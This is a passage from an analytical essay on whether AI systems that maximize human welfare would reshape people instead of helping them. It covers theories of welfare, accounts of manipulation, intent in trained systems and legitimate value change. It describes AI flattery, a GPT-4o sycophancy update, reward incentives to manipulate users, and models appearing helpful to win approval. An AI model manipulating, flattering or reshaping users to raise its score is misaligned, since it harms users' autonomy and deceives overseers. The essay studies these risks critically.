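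One of their proposed measures would be harder to satisfy by flattery. It counts a system as successful if it helps someone complete a task while building the skills to do it alone later. Ana could take a violin exam without the AI, and her result would not depend on how pleased she was with her lessons. Laukkonen and colleagues want studies that follow people over time to find out whether an assistant supports growth or becomes a crutch. They note that existing evaluations, such as the Flourishing AI Benchmark, mostly consist of single questions and answers. Those can show whether a model's advice sounds good for people, but not whether anyone who takes it flourishes.

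All three papers try to avoid having developers choose the list alone. Anderson and colleagues leave the choice of mode to the user, though they admit that defaults, labels and framing can steer that choice. Ruan argues that the more consequential a system is, the less legitimate it is for its developer alone to define its values. Ruan wants democratic procedures with protection for minorities, but warns that states, companies, experts or majorities could capture the process.

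Laukkonen and colleagues would let many communities adapt models to their own ideas of a good life. They contrast this with China, where the law requires generative AI to follow the Communist Party's core socialist values. They describe one step towards public input, a project in which about 1,000 people, chosen to be demographically representative, helped write principles for one of Anthropic's models. The resulting model showed less social bias and performed equally well on benchmarks. But they don't claim that this pluralism is neutral. Some cultures reject individual liberty, and they accept that any choice of values will strike many people as harmful. They also leave open when an AI may, for the sake of a person's long-term flourishing, resist what she says she wants.

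Letting people write their own lists would address much of the worry about imposed ideals, provided the AI doesn't influence what they write. Laukkonen and colleagues want future models to help people clarify their values and revisit important decisions over time. If Ana's assistant does this every week and its score depends on her list, it could raise its score by steering her toward valuing whatever is easiest to provide.

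## Whether any theory of welfare resists reshaping

Some theories of welfare combine a state of mind, such as satisfaction or enjoyment, with a requirement about what it is directed at or where it came from. For example, if Ana's view of her life counted only when she had come to it in the right way, an AI would gain less by steering what she values. These theories are the best candidates for resisting reshaping, because an AI that produces the state of mind directly may not meet the requirement.

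### Satisfaction with life

Social scientists often measure welfare by asking people how satisfied they are with their lives overall, on a scale from 0 to 10. According to life satisfaction theories, welfare consists in this judgement, which is not just evidence of it. Plant (2025), in *Life satisfaction and its discontents*, traces the appeal of these theories to the idea that each person decides what makes her own life go well. He describes a poor and miserable painter who still judges that his life is going better than it would if he became an accountant. It seems odd to insist that he would be better off as an accountant when he disagrees.

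Plant rejects these theories, partly because they make welfare too easy to get. If Ana's judgement determines how well her life is going, she can have the best possible life by deciding that she already has it. Plant calls this automaximisation. He says he has decided to judge his own life as going maximally well, as an easy precaution in case the theory is true. Researchers usually study how income, health and relationships affect satisfaction, so that governments can provide more of what helps. Plant points out that anyone who accepts the theory should be excited by the shortcut of encouraging people to rate their lives as perfect as they are.

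In an online discussion of *Life satisfaction and its discontents*, one commenter doubted that people can simply choose to believe this about their lives, but noted that someone could still physically alter the part of the brain that makes the judgement. An AI that could do that wouldn't need Ana's cooperation.

Plant argues that life satisfaction theories are the same as Parfit's global preference theory. Parfit also counts the preferences a person would have had in the other lives open to her. If she would be mildly glad of one life and very glad of another, the second is better for her. So an AI that aimed at life satisfaction would have a reason to make Ana ecstatic about her life, not just content with it. If people can also revise their judgments of earlier years, as Plant thinks these theories allow, the AI could improve Ana's whole childhood in an afternoon by changing how she looks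 back on it.

Plant's other main objection is that dogs and some people with cognitive disabilities can't judge their lives as a whole, so the theory implies that nothing is good or bad for them. If an AI's target is the average verdict of everyone who can judge their life, it could also raise that average by making dissatisfied people unable to judge theirs.

L. W. Sumner's version is more demanding. Hawkins explains in *Well-Being, Autonomy, and the Horizon Problem* that for Sumner, happiness includes a felt sense of fulfilment as well as a favourable judgement. Happiness counts towards welfare only if it is authentic, meaning informed and autonomous. It is informed if learning more wouldn't change the person's assessment of her life, so it doesn't count if she is happy only because she doesn't know about her partner's affairs. It is autonomous if the values behind the assessment are her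 own and don't come from manipulation. An AI with this target couldn't score well by lying to Ana about her brother or by secretly lowering her standards.

Plant thinks automaximisation is still possible under both conditions. Ana could decide that her life is perfect because two is a prime number. Her reason is true, and nobody manipulated her into adopting it. *Authentic Happiness* (2010) similarly argues that Sumner's conditions lead to an extreme form of subjectivism. Ana's judgement might not make her feel fulfilled, but the AI could produce that feeling with a drug, because the autonomy condition covers her values and not her moods. The AI could leave her values alone and tell her exactly what it has done. If she doesn't mind and still feels fulfilled, her happiness seems to meet both conditions.

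### Enjoying what is worth enjoying

Parfit suggested that hedonists and list theorists had each seen half of the truth. Pleasure in worthless things may have little value, and so may knowledge or love that brings no pleasure. On this view, a person's good consists in having things like knowledge, love and an awareness of beauty while strongly wanting them. *On 'Hybrid' Theories of Personal Good* (Hurka 2019) discusses this proposal along with related ones by Susan Wolf and Shelly Kagan.

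Some hybrid theories give pleasure and good things a little value even apart from each other, so an AI could still score well by supplying enormous amounts of mindless pleasure. Stricter versions value them only in combination. Hurka adds that the pleasure has to be directed at the good thing. Someone who enjoys a chocolate while reading a poem that bores him doesn't meet this condition, because his pleasure is in the chocolate. Kagan also requires that the good thing cause the pleasure. An AI therefore couldn't meet the target by stimulating Ana's brain whenever she had a poem in front of her. It would have to change her taste so that the poem itself delighted her.

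But, as with pleasure adjusted for desert, the AI wouldn't need to help her get anything new. Ana knows some history, has friends who love her, and passes a row of fine old trees on her evening walk, though she barely notices any of this. The AI could make her care about these things with much less effort than it would take to teach her the violin, and without deceiving her.

Hurka's account of hybrid theories also explains why Ana's wishes might not stop the AI. He argues that enjoying something good adds value because enjoyment is a fitting response to it, and that whether it is fitting doesn't depend on any further attitude of hers. On his reading, both halves of a hybrid theory are therefore objective, although the theory seems to take her point of view into account. Her delight in the trees would count even if she had wanted to keep her mind on the violin.

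Painful attitudes can be fitting too. Hurka says a hybrid theory can find some value in a person's shame at a malicious desire she really has. A theorist could also hold that Ana's sorrow about her brother is a fitting response to their quarrel, so an AI would lose some value by removing it. This gives her some protection, but enough joy in the trees could outweigh the loss.

Many people would see little wrong with getting Ana to notice the trees, since good teachers do much the same. This change is far less alarming than forcing bliss on someone or giving them a desire about the moon. A better theory of welfare may not prevent reshaping, but it can make the results closer to what people would choose.

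### Fulfilling one's own nature

Daniel Haybron ties happiness more closely to the individual. In *Happiness, the Self and Human Flourishing* (2008), he argues that well-being consists in fulfilling our natures, partly through authentic happiness. He thinks of happiness as an emotional state and, according to a review of his book *The Pursuit of Unhappiness*, accepts that someone can be happy after brainwashing or inside an experience machine. But the happiness he considers truly valuable fulfils a person's emotional nature. If Ana comes alive when she plays music, contentment in a waiting room wouldn't fulfil her.

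The AI could respond by changing her nature, for example by making her so placid that a quiet life suited her perfectly. If her welfare depends on the nature she has at the time, this raises the AI's score in the same way as preference editing. Tying welfare to her original nature would remove this gain, but then the welfare of a woman whose temperament has mellowed by sixty would still depend on meeting the emotional needs she had at twenty.

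| Theory | What it excludes | Low-effort alteration that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction | Very little | Convince Ana that her life is already perfect |
| Authentic happiness | Satisfaction based on ignorance or manipulation | Lift her mood openly and leave her values alone |
| Enjoying what is worth enjoying | Pleasure in worthless things | Make her delight in good things she already has |
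| Nature-fulfilment | Happiness that doesn't suit her | Give her a temperament that suits an easy life |

### The general argument

These cases suggest an argument that could apply to any theory of welfare:

1. Every plausible theory makes a person's welfare depend partly on facts about that person.
2. A capable enough optimizer can change those facts.
3. Some change to the person will score higher, at less cost, than the help she would choose.
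4. So every plausible theory will sometimes favour reshaping when an optimizer uses it as a target.

The third premise is stronger than the argument needs. Let $\Delta W$ be how much more an alteration scores than help does, and $\Delta c$ how much more it costs. An optimizer that gives cost a weight of $\lambda$ prefers the alteration whenever

$$\Delta W > \lambda\,\Delta c$$

An AI pursuing a welfare objective could favor altering people over helping them, even if altering them is harder, provided the alteration scores high enough to make up for the added difficulty. A theory of welfare can resist this by giving the alteration a lower score or by making it harder to carry out.

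The conclusion that each theory will favour reshaping in some circumstances is fairly weak. It isn't an objection by itself, because some reshaping is welcome. A critic also has to argue that some of the reshaping the theories favour would wrong people or leave them worse off.

The first premise, that a person's welfare depends at least partly on the person, is hard to deny. If it were false, Ana's life could be going very well whatever she felt, wanted, knew or did. Her income doesn't depend on her feelings, but income is only a means to welfare. Even an AI that aimed to raise her income could have a reason to change her, perhaps into someone who works all the time.

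The third premise is empirical, and at present it may often be false. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, most of the effect of AI persuasion wore off within months, and changing someone's temperament would be much harder than changing her opinion about a policy. Extra conditions also make people harder to change. If the AI also had to keep Ana fully informed and let her reach the change by her own reflection, changing her taste might take more effort than it was worth.

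Combining theories might make it even harder to meet the objective by changing people. Laukkonen and colleagues prefer not to choose between theories, because they think the elements of welfare support one another. Virtues help people achieve meaningful goals, which bring satisfaction and happiness. An AI that had to improve all of these couldn't succeed by raising only Ana's mood. But a single alteration might improve them all. If the AI gave her a talent for drawing trees and a sincere passion for it, she could be happy, satisfied and accomplished without ever picking up the violin. A more capable AI would probably find such an alteration easier to make.

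### Arranging the right history

A defender of welfare targets can reply to the second premise by appealing to a person's history. An AI can change what Ana is like, but not how she came to be that way. If her welfare depends partly on her history, some changes will never make her better off, however pleased she is with them afterwards.

Sumner thinks the most promising account of autonomy is John Christman's. On this account, whether a value is a person's own depends on how she acquired it. It is her own only if she wouldn't have resisted acquiring it had she been able to reflect and paid attention to what was happening. If an AI deleted Ana's love of the violin while she slept, the values behind her new contentment would fail this test, and nothing the AI did later could make them pass.

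Hawkins illustrates the appeal of this approach with Deepa Mehta's film *Water*, set among Hindu widows in the 1930s. Custom forces many of them to live in poverty and isolation. One widow, Shakuntala, hears that families invented the rules to avoid the expense of supporting widows. This changes how she sees her own values, and she eventually helps a child widow escape.

But Hawkins also shows that a harmful upbringing can pass Christman's test. She imagines a woman whose loving parents raised her to be subservient. They forbade her to mix with neighbours who thought differently and sent her to a school that severely punished girls who thought for themselves. What people resist depends on the values they already have, so even if the woman had reflected on her education, she might not have resisted it. She trusted the people around her and had no other values that would have made her object.

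An AI could therefore arrange a suitable history in advance. It could earn Ana's trust through years of good advice, encourage a taste for a quieter life, and only then suggest that she give up the violin. She could reflect carefully at each stage and agree, using the values that the previous stage had left her with, even though she would have refused the last step when she first met the AI.

A theorist could require the original Ana to accept the whole sequence of changes. This would rule out the AI's plan, but it would also rule out many good changes, since few people at twenty would accept everything they will value at sixty. And if the AI is there from a child's birth, the child has no earlier values to consult.

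On a stricter theory, no attitude that the AI had helped to form would count, so the AI couldn't get round the condition by planning ahead. This is probably the best counterexample to the claim that every possible theory leaves room for reshaping, but it isn't a plausible theory of welfare. If lessons from the AI gave Ana a love of Bach, her pleasure in his music wouldn't count at all, though the same pleasure would count in full if it came from a human teacher's lessons. A developer might have good reason to ignore pleasure that the AI helped to create when scoring the AI, but that pleasure seems just as good for Ana.

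### Fixing the standard

A theory can also challenge the third premise by using one standard throughout, so an AI gains nothing by trying to change it. But using Ana's original preferences or temperament leads to lock-in, and using a list of goods leads to imposition. A fixed standard also doesn't stop the AI from changing Ana so that she meets it, as Derek's case showed.

One of Hawkins's examples shows how harmful lock-in could be. Celie, the main character of Alice Walker's novel *The Color Purple*, has a husband who beats her and tells her she is stupid and ugly. She comes to believe him, so she doesn't realize how much better her life could be. Two friends who refuse to accept such treatment in their own lives gradually change how she sees herself, and she eventually leaves him. Hawkins doubts that information alone would have been enough, because Celie could have known what she was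 capable of and still not have valued her options properly. A theory tied to Celie's early view of herself would resist reshaping, but for the same reason, much of what her friends did for her wouldn't count as a benefit.

A theorist could instead treat manipulation as a harm that no other gain can make up for. Parfit lists being manipulated and deceived among the things that may be bad for people regardless of what they want. If avoiding these harms took absolute priority, an AI with this target wouldn't manipulate Ana to improve her life in other ways, though it might still do so to save her from worse manipulation. But this priority is too extreme as a claim about welfare. If a friend manipulated Ana into seeing a doctor who saved her life, it would imply that she would have been better off dying without the manipulation. A ban on manipulation is much more plausible as a rule about how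 to treat people than as an account of what is good for them.

### Faults in theories and faults in maximizing

When an AI reshapes Ana because a theory of welfare favours it, the fault may lie in the theory or in the decision to maximize it. One way to tell is to imagine the same change happening by accident, so that nobody has wronged her. If she hits her head and wakes up convinced that her life is perfect because two is a prime number, few people would think the accident had done her any good. This counts against life satisfaction theories. If she instead wakes up with a new love of old trees and a little less interest in the violin, she may well have been lucky, so this case doesn't count much against hybrid theories. An AI that deliberately changed her in the same way without asking would still have wronged her.

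Plant adapts a question from Plato to show what is wrong with life satisfaction theories. He asks whether someone's life is going well because she judges that it is, or whether she judges that it is because it is going well. He finds the second answer much more plausible. If it is right, her judgement is a proxy for her welfare, and an AI that inflates it makes the measurement worse without making her better off. Plant still thinks life satisfaction surveys are useful, because a question takes about 30 seconds to answer and the answers probably contain information about welfare, whatever it consists in.

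A theory can also be true without being a good objective for an AI. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) draws on a philosophical distinction between standards of rightness, which define what makes an outcome or action right, and decision procedures, which are methods for choosing what to do. The paper applies it to combining many people's preferences, but the distinction also applies to one person's welfare. A hedonist can believe that only pleasure is good for Ana and still want her AI to follow a rule against altering her brain.

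Errors in the target are another reason not to maximize it. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, analyse fixed objectives that score outcomes regardless of how the AI brings them about. They write $r^*$ for what the designer really prefers and $\hat r$ for the approximation that the AI maximizes. If the designer conveys those preferences in a message of $k$ bits, then

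$$k \ge I(r^*;\hat r)$$

where $I$ is the mutual information, the amount that the approximation reveals about the real preferences. Under the conditions they set out, a safe approximation would have to contain so much information that no designer could realistically supply it. A sufficiently capable AI that maximizes a less informative one tends to produce a catastrophe, which they define as doing worse than a threshold no higher than the best result an AI could get with no knowledge of the world or of the designer's preferences. An AI that behaved randomly would be safe under the same conditions, because it would lack the competence to do much damage.

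Their result depends on those conditions and concerns wrong objectives. An AI can still have reason to reshape people when its objective is right, as with one that measures pleasure perfectly and gives Ana bliss she doesn't want. Marklund and his co-authors also prove that limiting an AI's capability by the right amount can prevent a catastrophe and still produce valuable results. An AI that can find Ana a violin teacher but can't alter her brain, or easily change her in other ways, may do a lot of good even with a flawed objective.

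### Norms for an assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should follow norms suited to their roles instead of maximizing the satisfaction of anyone's preferences. One of their reasons is that even well-informed preferences can change, so it is unclear which ones an assistant should satisfy.

On this account, a good assistant doesn't assume it knows what someone values. It helps a person make an informed decision when she faces a hard choice, without claiming to know which option is best or trying to optimize her life. It lets her values change but doesn't manipulate them, and it respects other people's interests too. Ana's assistant would find her a violin teacher, offer to contact her brother and tell her plainly if he refused to meet. It might mention that some people make peace with an estrangement, but it would leave that choice to her. Because it wouldn't be trying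 to raise a measure of her welfare, it would have no incentive to make her easier to satisfy.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers already do something like this, though they call it training on preferences. People who compare a model's replies usually judge whether the replies are helpful, truthful or harmless, not whether they would want such replies for themselves, so their choices are evidence about a standard of good assistance. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also accept maximizing a score for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people can readily weigh quality against cost. For broader systems, they want everyone affected to negotiate the norms, with different norms for different kinds of system.

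Defenders of welfare targets can reply that such norms depend on some idea of welfare, since an assistant can't avoid harming people without some view of what harms them. But that view can be much less detailed than the one a maximizer needs. The assistant has to know that gambling away a salary is usually bad for someone, but it doesn't have to rank every life that person could lead.

Defenders can also object that following good norms may leave people worse off. Suppose Alice's assistant is honest and respectful, and she goes on eating badly. Her health gives the developers a reason to reconsider their norms. They could keep whichever sets of norms leave people better off over several years. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that someone could justify norms by their consequences, although they prefer to base them on mutual agreement. Choosing norms this way is safer than letting an assistant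 look for whatever raises Alice's welfare score, but it can still favor norms that reshape people. A company that tests hundreds of sets of norms and keeps the one with the highest reported satisfaction may end up with assistants that lower their users' standards, even though no assistant is trying to.

Giving up outcome-based objectives altogether would also limit what AI could achieve. Marklund and colleagues note that a designer who doesn't know how to cure cancer can still reward an AI for curing it, whereas an AI that only imitates people can't be expected to do what people don't know how to do. But designers can reject welfare as a target without giving up narrower outcome-based objectives, such as one that rewards a cure but not everything that might raise a patient's welfare. Narrow objectives can still have dangerous side effects.

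Role norms have a practical weakness too. If developers train an assistant to maximize its ratings for following the norms, it can learn to win approval by looking like a good assistant instead of being one. OpenAI's rules already discouraged sycophancy when an update to GPT-4o made it flatter users, so writing down a norm isn't enough to make a model follow it.

Norms are also harder to write for roles that involve changing people. An assistant that books flights can do its job without affecting anyone's values, but a therapy chatbot can't. Charlie's chatbot may have to get him to question patterns of thought that he at first endorses. Under the norms that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe, the chatbot is allowed to support changes he reaches through acceptable kinds of reflection, but it must not manipulate him. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't obvious how to tell legitimate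 value changes from illegitimate ones.

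## How to tell manipulation from legitimate influence

An autonomy constraint is a limit on how an AI may influence people, whatever welfare target it pursues. A useful constraint would let a chatbot question Charlie's unhealthy patterns of thought and let a tutor change what Ana hears in her own playing, but it would stop either system from making people easier to please. The obvious constraint is a ban on manipulation, but philosophers disagree about what manipulation is.

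### Four accounts of manipulation

One idea is that manipulation bypasses a person's reason. If subliminal advertising worked as well as people imagine, a message could make someone buy a drink without giving her anything to think about, and most people would call that manipulation. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out that everyday manipulation rarely works like this. Someone who makes a friend feel guilty still leaves her to think it over and decide. Moti Gorin describes a politician who uses biblical references so that religious voters will think he is like them. His plan works only if they can reason from that to voting for him. A looser version of the account, which counts every non-rational influence as manipulation, is too broad because it would include graphic warnings about smoking and even dressing up for a job interview.

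Others think of manipulation as trickery. Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that there are ideals for beliefs, desires and emotions. A belief should be true, for example, and an emotion should suit the situation. Manipulating someone means trying to make her fall short of these ideals. This explains what Iago does to Othello, but not nagging or emotional blackmail, whose victims may see their situation clearly. It also doesn't easily explain manipulation that improves a decision. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum imagine someone who loves martinis but agrees he shouldn't spend the evening drinking them. His friends post articles about the calories in alcohol where they know he'll see them, and he stays sober. He has made the better decision, but he would feel manipulated if he found out why they posted the articles.

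Pressure explains why nagging can be manipulative. In 1986 Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King placed manipulation between rational persuasion and coercion. They describe a patient who takes a drug because his doctor will be upset if he doesn't. He could refuse, but it would be awkward. Pressure doesn't explain why lying can be manipulative, though. Noggle's recent theory (2025) covers both nagging and lying by defining manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake. He thinks people who give in to pressure make the mistake of acting against their own better judgement. But they don't always do that. A parent who buys a nagging teenager a phone may have sensibly decided that the peace is worth the money.

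Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target isn't consciously aware of and couldn't easily notice. Their definition covers the articles about alcohol, but not most guilt trips and nagging, which are usually obvious to the target. They reply that someone who knows about a guilt trip has been coerced if they can't resist it, and has simply acted on a bad reason if they can. A constraint based on this definition would allow an AI to wear people down openly.

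*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) adapts the idea to AI and defines manipulation as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective hidden from the user. Alice's assistant fits this definition if she doesn't know that it soothes her in order to raise her satisfaction. If a notice on the screen disclosed this, the objective would no longer be hidden, but she might keep eating badly.

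The table applies the four accounts to things an AI might do to Ana.

| What the AI does | Bypasses reason | Trickery | Pressure | Hidden influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes her love of the violin while she sleeps | Yes | Unclear | No | Yes |
| Forgets to book a lesson and blames the teacher | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sulks whenever she skips practice | No | No | Yes | No |
| Lifts her mood with a treatment she asked for | Yes | No | No | No |
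| Teaches her to hear when she is out of tune | No | No | No | No |

A developer's rule against anything with a yes in any column seems too strict. It would forbid the deletion, the lie and the sulking, and allow the ear training, but it would also forbid the treatment, which seems no worse than an antidepressant that a patient has asked her doctor for.

Shlomo Cohen (2025) argues that no set of conditions can define manipulation, because cases only resemble the clearest examples to varying degrees. A developer still has to decide which cases count as manipulation. Cass Sunstein, who proposes a legal right against manipulation, thinks an approximate definition is enough for such a right if it identifies the kinds of manipulation that governments should regulate.

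An AI can't avoid all non-rational influence. A surgeon has to describe an operation by its survival rate or its death rate, and patients seem more willing to have it if they hear that 90% survive than if they hear that 10% die. Deliberately choosing the wording can still be manipulative, though some people conclude otherwise because some wording is inevitable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man travelling to a job interview on a crowded subway train. He can't avoid bumping into people, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. Likewise, an assistant has to mention something first, but that doesn't justify choosing whatever order makes Ana easiest to please.

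### Incentives, covertness and harm

Philosophers devised most of these accounts with human manipulators in mind. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) examines how an AI could manipulate people without its designers intending it to, and describes such manipulation by four features: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases its reward during training. In a diagram of causes and effects, this means that a path runs from the system's action to its reward through the person:

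$$\text{action} \rightarrow \text{person's state} \rightarrow \text{reward}$$

This is narrower than the influence incentive defined earlier, which also includes changes that bring the AI no reward. An assistant trained on Ana's ratings has this narrower kind of incentive to flatter her, because flattery improves her mood and her mood affects her ratings. But the assistant may never act on it, perhaps because its training was too short. A language model can also learn manipulation by imitating the novels and internet text it was trained on, even if its objective gives it no reason to influence anyone. So an incentive is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation, though removing the incentive is one of the more practical ways to prevent it.

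Covertness is the degree to which someone is unaware of how a system is trying to change her. Carroll, Chan and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it. They say that if she knows about the influence and meaningfully assents, the AI is persuading her, and if she knows and doesn't assent, it is coercing her. Their account of coercion seems too broad, since an assistant that sulks isn't forcing Ana to practise. It is also unclear what a person must know for the influence not to be covert. She may realize that she is talking to an AI without knowing how its developers trained it, and even they may not understand the strategies it has learned. Asking people whether a system influenced them is unreliable because the question can prompt them to say yes. People can also fail to notice influence, as participants in the experiment by Teng and colleagues apparently did. *Strengthening the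 EU AI Act* (2023) treats covertness as a good proxy for manipulation, but warns that relying on it can backfire.

Carroll and Chan's paper discusses one definition of harm under which an action harms someone if she would have been better off without it. To apply this definition, a developer needs a no-action baseline and a theory of welfare, which brings back all the disagreements about what is good for Ana. Some researchers avoid these disagreements by counting all intentional influence as manipulation, whether or not it does harm. But then a program that chooses the order of maths exercises to help pupils learn would be manipulating them, even though it would be useless if it didn't try to influence what they believe.

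### Ascribing intent to a trained system

One test for manipulation is whether the system intended the behaviour or did it by accident. During training, a system may randomly try an action that is covert, harmful and well rewarded. It would be odd to call that manipulation if the system never did it again. Carroll, Chan and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if people can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. They stress that this makes no claim about whether the system has a mind, and that designers remain responsible for what it does.

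Henry Ashton, who co-wrote the paper, has proposed a more detailed test. A system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it. Three of these conditions are fairly easy to check for an assistant that flatters Ana during training. It could have criticized her playing, it receives her rating, and its training rewards high ratings. Foresight is much harder to establish. The assistant may flatter her because it predicts that she'll be pleased, or only because similar replies earned rewards in the past. To find out, researchers would need to know how it represents the world, which is implicit in parameters they can only partly interpret. The assistant's written reasoning may not help either, since the reasoning of the therapy model that Williams and colleagues trained usually described its harmful replies as good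 for the user.

Researchers could study behaviour instead. Zachary Kenton and colleagues define an agent roughly as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A developer could therefore retrain Ana's assistant with users who dislike flattery. If it stopped flattering them and found another way to keep its ratings high, the flattery had depended on the ratings it brought. But almost any system trained by reward would adapt like this, whether or not it plans anything. The test can show that a behaviour is systematic, which may be enough for an autonomy constraint.

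People can also manipulate others without consciously intending to. In an example from Kate Manne, Joan gives extravagant gifts to relatives who she thinks neglect her, without realizing that the gifts are a way of making them feel guilty. Michael Klenk (2022) bases manipulation on carelessness. On his view, a manipulator disregards whether the method of influence reveals reasons for the other person to think, feel or act as the manipulator wants. This suits AI because nobody has to find a plan inside the system. If developers reward an assistant only for high ratings, its training doesn't distinguish a reply that gave Ana a good reason from one that merely charmed her. But on Klenk's view, an AI maths tutor trained only on test results might also count as manipulative if it learned to award badges to keep pupils practising.

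### Ammann's problem of legitimate value change

An AI that never manipulated anyone could still do wrong by preventing legitimate changes to people's values. In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, Nora Ammann argues that people's values are malleable, and that some changes to them are legitimate while others are not. AI systems are increasingly able to affect how values change, so she argues that developers have to make sure AI neither causes illegitimate changes nor prevents legitimate ones.

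Ammann calls a change in someone's values legitimate if it came about in an acceptable way, whether or not the new values are better. For example, Daniel is bored by jazz but suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening closely and going to concerts until he loves it. Elsa comes to love jazz because she joins a cult that venerates it and uses psychological techniques and drugs on its members. They end up with the same taste, but most people would object only to how Elsa acquired hers.

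Ammann explains the difference by self-determination, meaning how far someone directs the change and can slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel could have given up at any time, whereas the cult undermined Elsa's ability to leave. A harder case is Finley, who becomes obsessed with jazz within weeks because a recommender system keeps showing videos about it. Nobody forced Finley to watch, but Finley never set out to learn about jazz, and such systems can encourage compulsive viewing. Ammann thinks this case has elements of both kinds of change, and concedes that self-determination doesn't settle every question.

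*The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, Ammann's series of posts, argues that good changes are blocked partly by "value collapse", an idea from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen. When people express a value as a number, they start to notice only what the number measures. A school that relies on grades may stop noticing curiosity, and then it can't discover that grades don't measure it. Ammann worries that AI will make this worse. If George asks an AI assistant to suggest a hobby and it considers only what he already values, he may never find one that would have changed his mind about what he likes.

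Her critics have attacked both the premise and the criterion. Some argue that people's most basic values, which include views about which changes are acceptable, never change. They think people change only their ideas about how to achieve those values. But they admit that actual people are too confused and inconsistent to have such fixed values.

Another objection is that people absorb the values of every new group they join, usually without directing the process. If a change is illegitimate because the person didn't direct it, few people have many legitimate values. Children are an obvious example, and Ammann says she still has to test her account on parenting and education.

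The ability to stop may also be the wrong requirement. Crossing a rope bridge can be a good idea even if stopping in the middle would be dangerous, and a course of therapy could be like that. Ammann thinks this objection has merit, but she is willing to lose some good changes because she thinks giving up on legitimacy risks much worse outcomes. For example, her standard would forbid pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful, unless people could somehow back out.

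### Consent before and endorsement after

A person's own view of a change might be a simpler test. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that only meta-preferences can separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones. One of them dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, because he feels he is missing out. A recommender that got him to enjoy mushrooms would help him, while one that kept him away from them would leave him with a preference he doesn't want. People also have preferences about how they change. Someone might be happy to acquire the taste by trying recipes but not by hypnosis.

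A recommender could predict how an item would change a user and ask for permission before showing it. Ashton and Franklin compare this to film classification, which warns viewers about a film's contents but not its effects on them. Requiring permission would allow the mushrooms and Ana's mood treatment, and forbid deleting her love of the violin while she slept. It would also forbid some good influences. Celie's friends never asked whether she wanted to think better of herself, and she might have said no while she still believed her husband.

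Advance consent can't be the only test for manipulation, because a person can be manipulated into consenting. Medical ethicists widely hold that such consent is invalid. If an AI gets Ana to agree to a change by exaggerating its benefits, her agreement doesn't make the change acceptable.

Endorsement after the change would let Celie's friends off, since she can look back and be glad of what they did. But Elsa would pass too. She sincerely says that jazz has enriched her life and that she's grateful to the cult. Her gratitude could be evidence that the change was good for her, but only if she would have been less likely to feel it after a bad change. For endorsement $E$,

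$$\frac{P(\text{good}\mid E)}{P(\text{bad}\mid E)} = \frac{P(E\mid \text{good})}{P(E\mid \text{bad})} \times \frac{P(\text{good})}{P(\text{bad})}$$

Suppose that good and bad changes are equally common. If people like Daniel, who change by their own efforts, endorse 80% of the good changes and 20% of the bad ones, an endorsement makes the odds 4 to 1 that the change was good. The cult works on its members until nearly all of them approve. If members endorse 99% of good changes and 90% of bad ones, Elsa's endorsement makes the odds only 1.1 to 1. If she regretted the change despite the cult's efforts, her regret would be much stronger evidence, making the odds 10 to 1 that the change was bad.

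These numbers are invented, and they depend on there being a fact about whether the change was good for Elsa. Her approval of her new values can't be what makes them good for her, even though she is the one living with them, because then the cult could justify any change by also making her approve of it. Her approval still matters to how people should treat her now, and it would be wrong to drug her again to restore her old tastes.

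An endorsement counts for more when the person has learned something. If Charlie rejects his old patterns of thought because he sees that they rest on a mistake, he is better placed to judge than before. Under the coding rules used by Sharma and colleagues, it isn't distortion when an AI corrects a factual misunderstanding and the user's values adjust naturally. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that other changes leave people no better informed. Elsa can come to love jazz without learning anything new, so her later view has no special authority over her earlier one.

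A developer could require both advance consent and later endorsement. Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest that Meta could ask people how much time they want to spend on Facebook next month, have its recommender take the answer into account, and ask them afterwards whether they approve of any change. They add that some of these wishes conflict with platforms' interests. Requiring both would rule out the cult's influence on Elsa if she never agreed to it. It would also rule out the influence of Celie's friends, because the combined test forbids every good change that requiring advance consent alone would wrongly forbid.

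It could still allow terrible changes. Ashton and Franklin admit that a recommender might change someone's meta-preferences first and then get permission for everything else. In one thought experiment, someone offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that will make him 1% more like a murderer. He accepts because the money could do a lot of good. Afterwards he minds murder slightly less, so he is glad he took the pill and slightly more willing to take another. If the offers continue, he could end up a killer even though he consented to every pill in advance and endorsed it afterwards.

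Ruan argues that the more power an AI has over how people form their preferences, the more safeguards it needs, including disclosure, reflective endorsement, and ways to contest and reverse its influence. Being able to reverse a change protects people only while they still want to go back, and neither Elsa nor the murderous Gandhi does. Endorsement would be better evidence if the person gave it after time away from whatever changed her. If Elsa left the cult for a year, made other friends and still loved jazz, we could trust her opinion much more. Waiting would also expose the influence of the feed that converted Bob, because it wears off, but it wouldn't expose Arneson's pill, because the pill's effects last.

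## Constraints on influence written into the objective

A developer who can't reliably tell good changes from bad ones could still limit an AI's influence by changing its objective. The AI would lose points for changing people, or gain nothing by it, so nobody would have to judge each change. Most designs of this kind compare what happens to a person against the no-action baseline.

### A price on change

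The simplest design subtracts a penalty for every departure from the baseline:

$$U(\pi) - k\,D(\pi, \pi_{\text{noop}})$$

Here $U(\pi)$ is the policy's score without the penalty, $D$ measures how far the policy moves the person from where she would have been without the AI, and $k$ is the penalty per unit of movement.

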